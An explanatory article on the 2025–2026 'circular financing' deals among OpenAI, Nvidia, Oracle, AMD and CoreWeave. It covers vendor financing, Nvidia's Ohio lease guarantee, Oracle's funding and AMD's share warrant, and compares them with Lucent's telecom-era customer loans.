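# Circular financing among OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, AMD and CoreWeave

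## What is circular financing, and why were the AI deals of 2025 given that name?

In circular financing, a supplier provides money or credit to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products, either directly or through other companies. Journalists and financial analysts took up the term in the autumn of 2025, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced several very large agreements with the firms that supply its computing power. Some of those firms were also investing in OpenAI, giving it their own shares, or investing in each other. Sceptics asked how much of the apparent demand for AI chips was funded by the chip industry itself.

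Five companies are central to the deals. Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) design and sell graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. Oracle, a long-established database company with a growing cloud business, and CoreWeave buy those chips, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a company that mainly rents out AI chips and often borrows to buy them. OpenAI rents computing power and sells access to its models to the public and businesses.

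Normally, ChatGPT subscribers pay OpenAI, OpenAI pays a cloud company, and the cloud company pays a chipmaker. In circular financing, money also flows the other way, from the chipmaker or the cloud company to its own customers. The economics writer Noah Smith (2025) adds in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that OpenAI was trying to cut out the middleman by creating its own computing capacity, which helps explain why it began dealing directly with chipmakers.

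### One trip round the loop

The simplest loop to trace starts in October 2024, when Nvidia took part in a $6.6 billion funding round for OpenAI, according to *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* by the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn (2025). OpenAI pays CoreWeave for data-centre capacity, and CoreWeave buys its chips from Nvidia, which books the purchases as revenue. By September 2025 CoreWeave had bought at least 250,000 GPUs, which Kahn prices at about $7.5 billion. Nvidia's money also entered the loop through CoreWeave itself. Nvidia owned about 7% of the company at the end of June 2025, a stake Kahn valued at about $3 billion in late September.

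Nobody can trace an individual dollar round this circuit, because OpenAI pools Nvidia's money with other investors' money and its customers' payments. The steps can also happen in a different order. CoreWeave borrows against Nvidia chips to supply OpenAI, and OpenAI's rent then helps to repay the lenders. Much of the money also comes from outside the circuit. Kahn cites a New Street Research estimate that every $10 billion Nvidia invests in OpenAI would bring Nvidia $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. If that is right, at least $25 billion of the $35 billion has to come from lenders, other shareholders or people who pay to use AI.

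The other deals differ from this pattern. AMD promised OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a fixed price (here one cent) once certain conditions are met. OpenAI buys AMD's chips and gets no cash from AMD, but it may get shares that it can sell. CoreWeave likewise gave OpenAI, its customer, $350 million in stock before going public. Oracle instead mainly passes money along, spending billions on Nvidia chips to earn rent from OpenAI.

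### How the deals got their name

The main announcements came within about five weeks. As Smith and Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Deals With Broadcom, AMD Show How Big AI Market Can Be* (2025) date them, they were:

- 15 September 2025: CoreWeave discloses a contract to sell cloud services to Nvidia.
- 22 September: Nvidia and OpenAI announce their partnership.
- 25 September: CoreWeave and OpenAI expand their cloud contracts.
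- 6 October: AMD and OpenAI announce a chip deal.
- 13 October: Broadcom, another chip company, announces an agreement with OpenAI.
- The same week: Oracle places a large order for AMD chips.

OpenAI's contract with Oracle was also public by late September, when Michael Cembalest (2025) discussed it in *The Blob*, a podcast for JPMorgan's clients. OpenAI (2025), however, described the Nvidia partnership as a letter of intent, which states what the parties plan to agree and usually does not bind them.

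Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition, used the term "circular spending" before these deals, in the January 2025 report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They had studied Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the investments of Amazon and Google in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and found contracts that required the AI developers to spend a large portion of the money on the investor's cloud services. The staff suggested that the cloud companies may have set these terms to reduce their potential losses.

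In September the sums grew larger and the investor was more famous. By the day after the Nvidia announcement, Bloomberg was reporting concerns about "circular financing". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein Research, told clients that the deal "will clearly fuel 'circular' concerns", and Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities called such deals "bubble-like behavior"; Kahn quotes them both. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025), by Emily Forgash and Agnee Ghosh, did the most to establish the label. It described the Nvidia and AMD agreements alongside those of Oracle and CoreWeave, and included a diagram of who was paying whom. It reported mounting concern that a web of transactions was "artificially propping up" the AI boom, a passage that NextDraft's *Circle Perk*, a daily newsletter, repeated.

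Cembalest used a more exact phrase, calling the AI boom a "vendor-financing circle", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's network of deals is propping up the AI boom*. The article explains that one company raises capital and puts it into another, which spends it on computing, so the money becomes revenue for a few suppliers. That revenue then supports higher valuations and further fundraising. Technology analyst Benedict Evans' *12 October 2025* (2025) also used the older term, describing the Nvidia agreement as a "vendor-finance deal" and AMD's as its parallel. The looser word "circular" prevailed, and Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) used it without explanation in its headline when reports emerged in July 2026 that Nvidia might backstop the financing of an OpenAI data centre (promise to pay if the expected payer did not).

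### Vendor financing, round-tripping and plain investment

Vendor financing means that a seller lends to a buyer, invests in it or guarantees its obligations so that the buyer can purchase from the seller. It is legal and common. Circular financing is a wider term that also covers money that passes through a third company on its way back to the seller. Neither term implies that the sale is fake.

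Round-tripping refers to sham trades in which money goes out and comes back only to make sales look larger. The SEC, the US securities regulator, described it in a report to Congress under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 as pre-arranged, simultaneous sales, often of the same product, that create a false impression of business activity. In one case, the SEC alleged that Homestore, an internet company, paid inflated sums to vendors, which used the money to buy advertising from two media companies. The media companies then allegedly bought advertising from Homestore, which recorded its own cash as revenue.

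The case of Unify, a software company, is closer to the AI deals. Unify allegedly invested in other companies, which used most or all of the money to buy Unify's products. This is the same circular structure as Nvidia's deals. The SEC objected that Unify had no reasonable expectation that the customers it funded would repay, and that it overstated its quarterly revenue by between 61% and 150%.

Because the path of the money alone cannot show whether a deal is round-tripping, one has to ask whether the customer wants the product and will use it, whether the seller can reasonably expect its loan or stake to be worth something, and whether outsiders know about the arrangement. The big AI deals of 2025 look like vendor financing on all three counts. The companies announced them in press releases, and the chips go into data centres that do real work. Disclosure has gaps, though. Kahn points out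 that many of Nvidia's smaller investments fall below the size at which it has to report them individually, even if they add up to something significant. Some coverage also blurs the terms. Becher (2025), in *Circular Financing Is Quietly Fueling the AI Boom*, for example, calls the AI deals "round-trip" transactions but describes vendor financing.

An ordinary strategic investment differs from both in that the investor's sales do not depend on it. For example, Nvidia bought about 4% of Intel for $5 billion in 2025. Intel makes chips that mostly complement Nvidia's and sometimes compete with them, and Nvidia did not buy the stake so that Intel could buy GPUs. The distinction is not sharp in practice, because an investor may want influence, technology and a loyal customer at once, and a customer with several sources of money may have bought the chips anyway.

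### A worked example

In an illustrative example that ignores tax and overheads, a vendor earns a gross margin of 75%, roughly Nvidia's own, so chips it sells for $100 cost it $25 to make. The vendor invests $100 in a customer at a fair price, and the customer spends all of it on the vendor's chips.

The vendor pays $100 for a stake in its customer, gets the $100 back when the customer buys chips, and spends $25 making them. It ends up with $25 less cash, but it reports $100 of revenue and $75 of gross profit, and it holds a stake that it values at $100. The profit consists entirely of the stake, because the vendor has in effect swapped chips that cost it $25 for shares that it values at $100.

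If the customer fails two years later, the vendor writes off its $100 stake. After the earlier $75 profit, its final loss is $25, which is what the chips cost to make. In general, the vendor's final result is the value of its stake minus $25, so it breaks even if the stake keeps a quarter of its value and gains $175 if the stake doubles.

The accounts are hard to interpret because the profit and any loss appear at different times. The vendor records the profit as part of its main business when it delivers the chips, and investors may take it as evidence of growth. Any loss appears years later as a loss on an investment, and the earlier revenue stays on the books because the sale did take place. In the meantime, the quality of the reported profit depends on an estimate of what a young company is worth.

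If chips are scarce and another customer was waiting with $100 in cash, the vendor gave up a sure $75 profit for a stake of uncertain value. If that stake becomes worthless, the vendor is $100 worse off than if it had sold to the other customer. But customers usually add money of their own. At New Street's ratio, a $100 investment would go with $350 of sales and $262.50 of gross profit. The vendor could then lose its whole stake and still be $162.50 ahead, provided the customer had paid its bills by then.

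### The telecom precedent

In 2025 the AI deals were most often compared to the loans that makers of telephone and internet equipment gave their customers around 2000. Lucent Technologies, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, was the most aggressive lender in a group that included Nortel and Motorola, according to Tech Monitor. Lucent had to offer long-term credit to win, or even bid for, contracts to build networks. Some of the borrowers were start-ups, and the largest commitments exceeded a billion dollars. The figures below come from Lucent's *Form 10-K* (2001) and *Annual Report 2002* (2002).

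| Lucent, years to 30 September | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $28.9bn | $21.3bn | $12.3bn |
| Loans and guarantees committed to customers, at year end | $8.1bn | $5.3bn | $1.3bn |
| Part of this that customers had drawn | $2.0bn | $3.0bn | $1.1bn |
| Reserves against the drawn part | – | $2.1bn | $0.95bn |
| Charge for bad debts and customer financing, in the year | $0.5bn | $2.2bn | $1.3bn |

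The $8.1 billion is the total Lucent had promised its customers. They had drawn only a quarter of it, and Lucent cancelled or let lapse much of the rest as the market worsened. By September 2001 Lucent expected to lose about 70% of the money then outstanding. Winstar, an American start-up carrier, had filed for bankruptcy protection in April, and One.Tel, for which Lucent had almost finished a mobile network, had followed in May. Those two and one other customer accounted for $1.3 billion of that year's charge. Lucent did get a little back, recording net recoveries of $223 million on bad debts and customer loans in fiscal 2003.

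Lucent's revenue fell by $16.6 billion, or 57%, in two years, mostly for reasons other than the lending. The fall was several times as much as customers owed under the programme at any of these year ends, and some of it came from businesses that Lucent had sold. Lucent blamed spending cuts by carriers, both established companies and start-ups, and said that its own stricter lending had also hurt sales. The loans made the slump worse because they failed when orders fell, and for the same reason. Lucent also had a lower gross margin than Nvidia has. It was 40.5% in fiscal 2000, so every $100 that a customer borrowed, spent with Lucent and never repaid cost Lucent $59.50, against $25 in the example above.

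Lucent's rivals did the same on a smaller scale. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reported that Nortel cut its credit commitments to customers from $4.1 billion at the end of 2000 to $2.8 billion within three months. Nortel had extended $150 million to NETtel, and the top bid for NETtel's assets after it went bankrupt was $21.4 million. Cisco had $2 billion available for customer financing in 2001 and had offered $1.1 billion of it, mostly as leases. According to Kahn, customer financing by the five largest equipment makers was more than 123% of their combined earnings just before the crash.

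The SEC charged Lucent with a $1.1 billion accounting fraud over side agreements, credits and other incentives that its staff had improperly granted or failed to disclose in at least ten sales in fiscal 2000. The case did not concern Lucent's loans to customers, which the company had reported in its filings.

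## How does Nvidia finance the companies that buy its chips?

Nvidia buys shares in its customers, promises to rent computing power that they cannot sell, and guarantees their payments to landlords. Its plan for OpenAI began in September 2025 as a very large share purchase. By August 2026, the largest part of the plan was a guarantee on data-centre leases, under which Nvidia may never have to pay anything.

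### The $100 billion letter of intent

Under the letter of intent of 22 September 2025, OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia would invest the money in stages as each gigawatt went into service, starting in the second half of 2026. That works out at about $10 billion per gigawatt.

Paying in stages protected Nvidia, because its payments would stop if OpenAI stopped building. This helped OpenAI less, because OpenAI would have needed money from others to put up the buildings before most of Nvidia's money arrived.

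The companies had hoped to settle the details within weeks, but they never signed a final contract. Nvidia warned its shareholders in November 2025 that it might not reach one. At the end of January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had stalled and that some people inside Nvidia had doubts about the deal. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters a few days later that the $100 billion was "never a commitment". He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount and Nvidia would decide one step at a time.

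Huang was right about the legal position, since the letter bound neither side. But by then, headline totals of AI deals had included the $100 billion alongside signed contracts for four months. OpenAI also needed the arrangement less, because it was raising money from Amazon and the Japanese investment group SoftBank in an ordinary funding round.

### $30 billion of shares

Nvidia put $30 billion into that round, less than a third of the sum in the letter. The round closed on 31 March 2026 and valued OpenAI at about $852 billion. At that valuation, $30 billion buys roughly 3.5% of the company, on top of the shares Nvidia bought in 2024.

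Even with share capital, OpenAI still had trouble leasing data centres because it has no investment-grade credit rating. A developer that borrows tens of billions of dollars to build a data centre has to show its lenders that somebody will pay the rent for many years. In its quarterly report for the period to July 2026, Nvidia told shareholders that AI model makers had plenty of demand for computing but could not get long-term infrastructure contracts on their own credit. Nvidia can borrow cheaply, and in August it used its own credit to support OpenAI.

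### The Ohio guarantee

The site is the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centres and lease them to OpenAI. Nvidia (2026) announced on 17 August that it would support the leases on the first 4.25 GW, with an option on the remaining 3.75 GW. OpenAI expects the first 0.8 GW to be running in 2028.

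Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in the company months earlier. Nvidia therefore owns part of the tenant, is buying part of the landlord, guarantees the lease between them and will sell the chips used at the site.

Nvidia set out the terms in an 8-K, the form on which US companies report major events to the SEC, and added to them in its quarterly report. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) and The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* both go through the 8-K. The guarantee works like this:

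1. SB Energy finishes a data centre and OpenAI's lease on it begins. Only then does Nvidia's guarantee for that building generally take effect. There are nine buildings, and Nvidia expects the first in its fiscal year 2029, which begins at the end of January 2028.
2. OpenAI fails to make payments under the lease, or becomes insolvent and defaults. Either event triggers the guarantee.
3. Nvidia chooses what happens next. It can take over the lease, have the building relet, start a sale, let the lease end, or wait for up to a year while covering certain project costs.
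4. SB Energy has to try to relet the building at the same price. If it cannot, it has to try to sell.
5. Nvidia pays the shortfall between the lease's "guaranteed minimum value" and whatever the new lease or the sale brings in. Its payments on all the leases together cannot exceed $105 billion.
6. OpenAI owes Nvidia everything that Nvidia has paid.

The table uses invented numbers for one building. The guaranteed minimum value is $10 billion when OpenAI defaults, and OpenAI's creditors, including Nvidia, eventually get back 20 cents on the dollar.

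| Invented example, $ billion | Relet at the old rent | Relet at a lower rent | Sold cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum value | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Recovered from new tenant or buyer | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Nvidia pays | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Nvidia gets back from OpenAI | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia's final loss | 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

If each of the nine buildings had a minimum value of $10 billion and SB Energy sold each for $4 billion, Nvidia would pay $54 billion. If the buildings were all worthless, it would pay $90 billion, still under the $105 billion cap. If the minimum values were $12 billion each, nine worthless buildings would produce a shortfall of $108 billion, and SB Energy or its lenders would bear the last $3 billion. State of AI points out that Nvidia's likely cost therefore depends more on the minimum values than on the cap. The 8-K does not disclose the minimum values.

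The rent a new tenant would pay would depend on why OpenAI failed. State of AI argues that OpenAI would probably fail when demand was weak and lenders were nervous, and that few companies would then take on 4.25 GW in rural Ohio. No campus of this size has come up for reletting, so there is no comparable rent to go by. Nvidia responds in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that a very wide range of customers use its systems and another one could take the space.

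Both could be right, in different circumstances. If OpenAI lost its customers to a rival while demand for AI kept growing, the rival would need data centres, so a finished one with a power supply would be valuable. If demand fell across the industry, Nvidia would face claims under the guarantee just as its chip sales were falling. Lucent's loans to its customers went bad in this way.

### What the guarantee covers, and for how long

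Each of the nine phases has a 20-year lease, according to the quarterly report. Some press accounts incorrectly give the length as ten years.

Nvidia's guarantee covers part of the rent and part of the power bill as well as the value of the property, but not the full cost of the site or everything OpenAI owes. Nvidia's quarterly report describes its guarantees as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments", and its blog post lists a residual-value commitment alongside those payments. The Next Web wrote that the guarantee covers what the buildings are worth and not what OpenAI owes, which is too narrow. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* adds that the contract covers transmission-related costs.

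The two descriptions can be reconciled because the guarantee sets a minimum value for a lease, and a lease is worth the payments the landlord can expect from it. Rent from a replacement tenant counts towards that minimum, as does the sale price if SB Energy sells.

### Is OpenAI's promise to repay worth anything?

State of AI calls the promise a loop because Nvidia pays only when OpenAI cannot, and OpenAI then owes Nvidia money that it does not have. This is largely true if OpenAI became insolvent, and Nvidia would then have to compete with other creditors for whatever was left.

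But the guarantee also covers missed payments by a solvent OpenAI. Suppose that in 2033 OpenAI is profitable but no longer wants an ageing site in Ohio. Without its promise to reimburse Nvidia, OpenAI could stop paying and leave Nvidia with the shortfall. With the promise, OpenAI would have to pay Nvidia back in full, so it would gain little by stopping. The promise protects Nvidia much less if OpenAI cannot afford to pay.

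### How the guarantee ends, and what Nvidia gets for it

The guarantee on each lease lasts at most 20 years. It ends sooner if OpenAI terminates the lease under its terms, if certain other customary events occur, or if OpenAI achieves "a satisfactory credit rating". Until then, Nvidia's exposure on each lease shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) concludes from the rating clause that Nvidia is lending OpenAI its balance sheet until the market no longer requires it, which seems a fair description. The clause also means that Nvidia is most exposed in the years when OpenAI is weakest.

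In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, "subject to limited exceptions" that the 8-K does not list. According to Futurum's *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center*, this shuts AMD and Broadcom out of the largest campus in OpenAI's pipeline.

Exclusivity could be worth more to Nvidia than the guarantee costs. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems at the site could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from about 1.5 million GPUs. At a 75% gross margin, that is $112 billion to $150 billion of gross profit, more than the guarantee's $105 billion cap. The buildings should also outlast several generations of chips.

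That calculation has two weaknesses. Nvidia might have made many of the sales anyway, since OpenAI was already planning to use about 12 GW of Nvidia systems. The guarantee also doesn't finance the chips, so somebody still has to pay for them. State of AI cites reports from July 2026 that Nvidia was separately discussing as much as $350 billion of support for buying the site's chips. If Nvidia financed those too and OpenAI then failed, Nvidia could lose money on both the buildings and the chips.

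### From $250 billion to $105 billion

The Wall Street Journal reported in late July that Nvidia was considering a guarantee of roughly $250 billion in financing for an OpenAI data center, and Nvidia's shares fell 5%. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that the planned guarantee was below $120 billion by mid-August. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) interprets the final figure as a sign of concern about artificial demand for chips.

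Most of the cut came from guaranteeing less of the campus. The July plan covered the whole site, which will have 8 GW of computing capacity, at about $31 billion per gigawatt. The signed version covers 4.25 GW at about $25 billion per gigawatt. At the July rate, a guarantee for 4.25 GW would have been about $133 billion, so about $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction comes from covering less of the site. The remaining $28 billion reflects better terms for Nvidia. Nvidia can add the rest of the site later if it chooses.

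### CoreWeave

Nvidia invests in CoreWeave, a neocloud that buys the chips itself. In January 2026 Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares at $87.20 each, nearly doubling the number it held. The following month, Nvidia told investors that the two companies aim to build more than 5 GW of data centres by 2030.

In a contract that CoreWeave disclosed on 15 September 2025, Nvidia promised to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers, up to April 2032. The contract's initial value is $6.3 billion, but Nvidia pays nothing if other customers buy all of CoreWeave's capacity.

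That promise is useful because CoreWeave pays for chips largely with borrowed money. Typically, it sets up a subsidiary to hold the chips and the contract with the customer who will use them. The lender takes both as collateral and releases the money in stages as the chips are bought and installed. The customer pays the subsidiary, which makes the loan payments before passing any money on to CoreWeave. In July 2025, for example, CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for its work for OpenAI.

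Chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, so a lender that seized them might not recover its money. The lender therefore relies mainly on the customer's contract with CoreWeave, and it could lose money if the customer leaves or fails before CoreWeave has repaid the loan. Nvidia's promise to take unsold capacity covers some of that risk, which also helps CoreWeave borrow to buy more chips from Nvidia.

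OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave come to about $22.4 billion. OpenAI signed the first, for $11.9 billion, in March 2025, and added up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September. It has committed to pay for services over several years, so most of the money has not yet been paid. With the first contract, OpenAI received $350 million of CoreWeave stock, equal to about 3% of the contract's value. The stock works rather like a rebate whose value depends on CoreWeave's share price, which OpenAI's own orders help to support.

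CoreWeave's revenue rose from $1.9 billion in 2024 to about $5.1 billion in 2025. Its debt also grew quickly, reaching $18.8 billion at the end of September 2025. That quarter, it made an operating profit of $52 million and owed $311 million in interest, so it depended on continued growth and on lenders' willingness to keep lending. It also depended on a few customers, and Microsoft alone provided 62% of its revenue in 2024. New contracts with OpenAI and Meta have reduced that dependence. By the autumn of 2025, CoreWeave said its largest customer accounted for about 35% of its backlog, the contracted revenue it had yet to earn.

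### The same promises to other cloud companies

In 2026 Nvidia turned the CoreWeave arrangement into a standard offer. Under what Nvidia calls AI cloud agreements, a cloud company buys Nvidia's systems and Nvidia commits to rent computing power from it, typically for six years. The cloud company can withdraw the capacity whenever another customer offers a better price. This reduces Nvidia's commitment, and in some cases Nvidia then gets a share of the revenue. By July 2026 these commitments totalled $36 billion, nearly six times the CoreWeave figure, with the first $6 billion due in fiscal 2028.

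Unlike a loan, a commitment to rent capacity that cloud companies can't sell to anyone else costs Nvidia nothing up front, and the best-run companies may never use it. But if demand weakened, Nvidia would have to rent that capacity, paying to use chips it had already sold.

Nvidia also guarantees some cloud companies' data-centre leases. As of July 2026, it could have to pay up to $3.5 billion on these guarantees, and the companies had put $712 million in escrow to cover part of that.

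A much larger plan is not yet final. In August 2026 Nvidia reached memorandums of understanding with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from other investors for AI infrastructure. The firms would decide which projects to fund. The plan would reduce Nvidia's role as a financier, but Nvidia could still choose to guarantee part of the residual value of some projects.

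### What Nvidia's new management has said

*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Huang resigned in November 2026 and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, also became interim chief executive. Kress told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia would keep helping customers with financing but was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to help.

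Kress said that Nvidia's guarantees apply only once a project's financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). She called this a clarification of existing terms. It changes little for the Ohio site, because Nvidia had already disclosed in August that each guarantee would generally start only with the lease on a finished building. The same article mentions reports that Kress had resisted some of Huang's deals and had reduced the Ohio guarantee from $250 billion.

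Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The most it could owe had risen from $108.5 billion in August to $118 billion. The Ohio cap had not changed, so the increase came from guarantees for other partners, which grew from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion.

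## How do OpenAI's Oracle contract and AMD warrant work?

Oracle has contracted to rent computing capacity to OpenAI and has to pay for most of it before OpenAI starts paying to use it. AMD sells chips for OpenAI's use and gives OpenAI a discount in the form of AMD shares. In these two deals, neither company buys OpenAI's shares or guarantees its rent.

### Oracle pays first

The Oracle contract is worth about $300 billion over five years, according to *Oracle Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026), and covers 4.5 GW of capacity. That averages $60 billion a year, nearly as much as Oracle's total revenue of about $67 billion in the year to May 2026.

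The money moves in this order:

1. Oracle raises money from lenders and shareholders.
2. It secures sites and power, and pays for the data centres.
3. It buys chips, many of them from Nvidia, and installs them.
4. It hands over each building when it is ready, and OpenAI starts paying for it.
5. Oracle uses those payments to cover its running costs and interest, and eventually to recover what it spent.

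The stages overlap, which shortens the wait. By September 2026, Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, according to Long Yue's *甲骨文电话会*, an account of that month's call with analysts. Across all its sites and customers, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of AI capacity in the quarter to August, nearly three times the previous quarter's total.

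Oracle's backlog was $455 billion in September 2025, when the OpenAI contract became public. It reached $638 billion in June 2026 and $664 billion in September 2026. At $300 billion, OpenAI's share would be roughly 66% of the September 2025 backlog and 45% of the September 2026 backlog. Its actual share in 2026 could be lower, because OpenAI has already used and paid for some capacity, or higher if it has ordered more. Oracle expects about half of the backlog to become revenue within three years, or roughly $110 billion a year. That is more than the $90 billion minimum it forecasts for its entire business in fiscal 2027, which ends in May 2027.

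The table combines figures from Cailian Press's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Free cash flow is a company's cash from operations minus its capital spending.

| Oracle, $ billion | Year to May 2026 | Quarter to August 2026 | Fiscal 2027 forecast | Fiscal 2029 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 55.7 | 28.5 | 90–95 | below the 2027–28 peak |
| Free cash flow | −23.7 | −5.4 | – | at least 30 |
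| Backlog at end of period | 638 | 664 | – | – |

The August quarter shows that Oracle does not always have to pay first. Its operations must have brought in about $23 billion of cash, more than its $19.3 billion of revenue, most likely because some customers paid in advance or some suppliers waited for their money. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told analysts that the AI contracts Oracle signed that quarter, worth over $30 billion, need no extra funding from Oracle because customers prepay or bring their own hardware. The OpenAI contract is a year older and may not have the same terms.

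### What "fully funded" means

By October 2026, Oracle's shares had fallen about 60% in a year. Investors had spent weeks asking whether it could afford to build infrastructure for OpenAI, according to *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026). Oracle responded at an investor day on 28 October, saying that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and promising to raise no more than $20 billion of new money up to fiscal 2030. Its shares rose as much as 14% that day, according to *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026).

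Oracle raised the $20 billion in November, about half in shares and half in debt. It had already sold $20 billion of shares separately, so about $30 billion of the $40 billion came from selling shares. Selling shares saves Oracle some interest but reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. The limit on new money excludes refinancing of old debt. Oracle also expects to bring its net debt below 3.5 times adjusted EBITDA, a standard measure of yearly earnings, by fiscal 2029.

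On 20 November Oracle said that it had secured all the funding it needs for the OpenAI contract, and repeated its target of more than $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029. It said any coverage claiming otherwise would be "incorrect and wrong", but did not say which reports it meant (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

Oracle's statement means that it will not need more outside money if its forecasts hold. It does not yet have the cash for the whole contract. The November money would cover only about a fifth of fiscal 2027's capital spending, and most of the rest has to come from what customers pay Oracle. Those forecasts could prove wrong if data centres open late or a large customer pays late. Analysts asked in September about possible delays in New Mexico and Wisconsin, and Magouyrk replied that neither site affects the forecasts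 for fiscal 2027.

Magouyrk also gave some evidence that other customers would want the capacity. Oracle had renewed or resold every GPU whose contract ended in the August quarter at 20% above the old price, and most of those chips were at least four years old. That is encouraging for the lenders, but chips from 2022 or earlier come from a much smaller fleet, and Oracle found customers for them while computing power was scarce. Finding new customers for several gigawatts at once would be much harder.

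### Is the Oracle contract circular?

From what Oracle has disclosed, its contract with OpenAI appears only weakly circular. OpenAI buys from Oracle, and the contract does not send Oracle's money to OpenAI. The circular link is Nvidia, which owns shares in OpenAI and sells chips to Oracle. Even if OpenAI spent all of the $30 billion that Nvidia invested in 2026 on this contract, it would cover only a tenth of the price. Oracle's and OpenAI's obligations to each other also do not depend on Nvidia keeping its stake.

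There may also be a shorter loop, in which a chipmaker finances Oracle's purchases of its chips. Oracle said in November that its funding includes "vendor financing", and that further private talks with vendors were "just additional options". It named no vendor and gave no amount. If a chipmaker is lending to Oracle or letting it pay later, that is circular financing in the plain sense. If the vendor makes power equipment or servers, the financing has little to do with chip demand. The amount also matters, because a few months' credit from suppliers is routine in most industries.

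The bigger problem with this contract is that Oracle has taken on debt and issued shares largely to serve one customer, and it depends on OpenAI's ability to pay. Oracle would face this risk even if Nvidia had never invested.

### AMD's discount in shares

AMD and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would deploy 6 GW of AMD's Instinct chips. OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025). It can buy through other companies, such as cloud providers. With the supply agreement, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each.

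OpenAI can't get the shares just by waiting. Each tranche has to pass three tests:

- **Purchases.** The first tranche vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt of its MI450 chips. OpenAI earns the full 160 million shares only if it and its approved buyers purchase all 6 GW.
- **Share price.** AMD's shares have to reach set targets, which rise to $600 for the final tranche.
- **Technical and commercial conditions.** OpenAI has to meet these before it can exercise the warrant, even for shares that have vested.

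AMD blacked out the detailed schedules in the public version of the warrant, so outsiders don't know how many shares are in each tranche or what the lower price targets are. Any shares that have not met all the conditions lapse on 5 October 2030, or earlier if AMD ends the supply agreement because of a breach by OpenAI.

The effect is like a rebate, as with the CoreWeave stock that OpenAI received. OpenAI or its cloud provider pays AMD for the chips, AMD later issues shares to OpenAI for almost nothing, and OpenAI can sell them, within some limits, and keep the money. Buying all 160 million shares would cost OpenAI $1.6 million, which it can cover by giving up a few thousand of the shares instead of paying cash. AMD's own documents support this reading. The warrant's text calls it a "material inducement" to sign the supply agreement, and the two companies agreed to treat it for tax as a "sales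 discount or allowance".

Because AMD promised shares rather than a sum of money, the discount grows when AMD's share price rises. AMD pays no cash, but its shareholders bear the cost because each ends up owning a smaller part of the company.

### What the warrant is worth

The table shows the value of all 160 million shares at three prices. According to VectorShift's summary of AMD's call with analysts in late 2025, AMD expected that the OpenAI deal could bring in "well over $100 billion" over the next few years. The last column uses $100 billion, so it overstates the discount if AMD's sales are higher.

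| AMD share price | Value of 160m shares | Per gigawatt | Share of $100bn of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $164.67 (last close before the deal, 3 October 2025) | $26.3bn | $4.4bn | 26% |
| About $484 (close on 3 November 2026) | $77.4bn | $12.9bn | 77% |
| $600 (condition for the final tranche) | $96.0bn | $16.0bn | 96% |

These values are for the full warrant, not what OpenAI has received. The final tranche could not vest at a share price of $484, however many chips OpenAI had bought. The values also change quickly. AMD's shares fell from $504.80 to $466.84 in one trading day at the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). That fall cut the value of OpenAI's potential stake by $6 billion. By 24 November the full warrant was worth about $72.6 billion, by Scott's calculation in *AMD Warrants Could Hand OpenAI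 And Meta $145 Billion In Stock* (2026).

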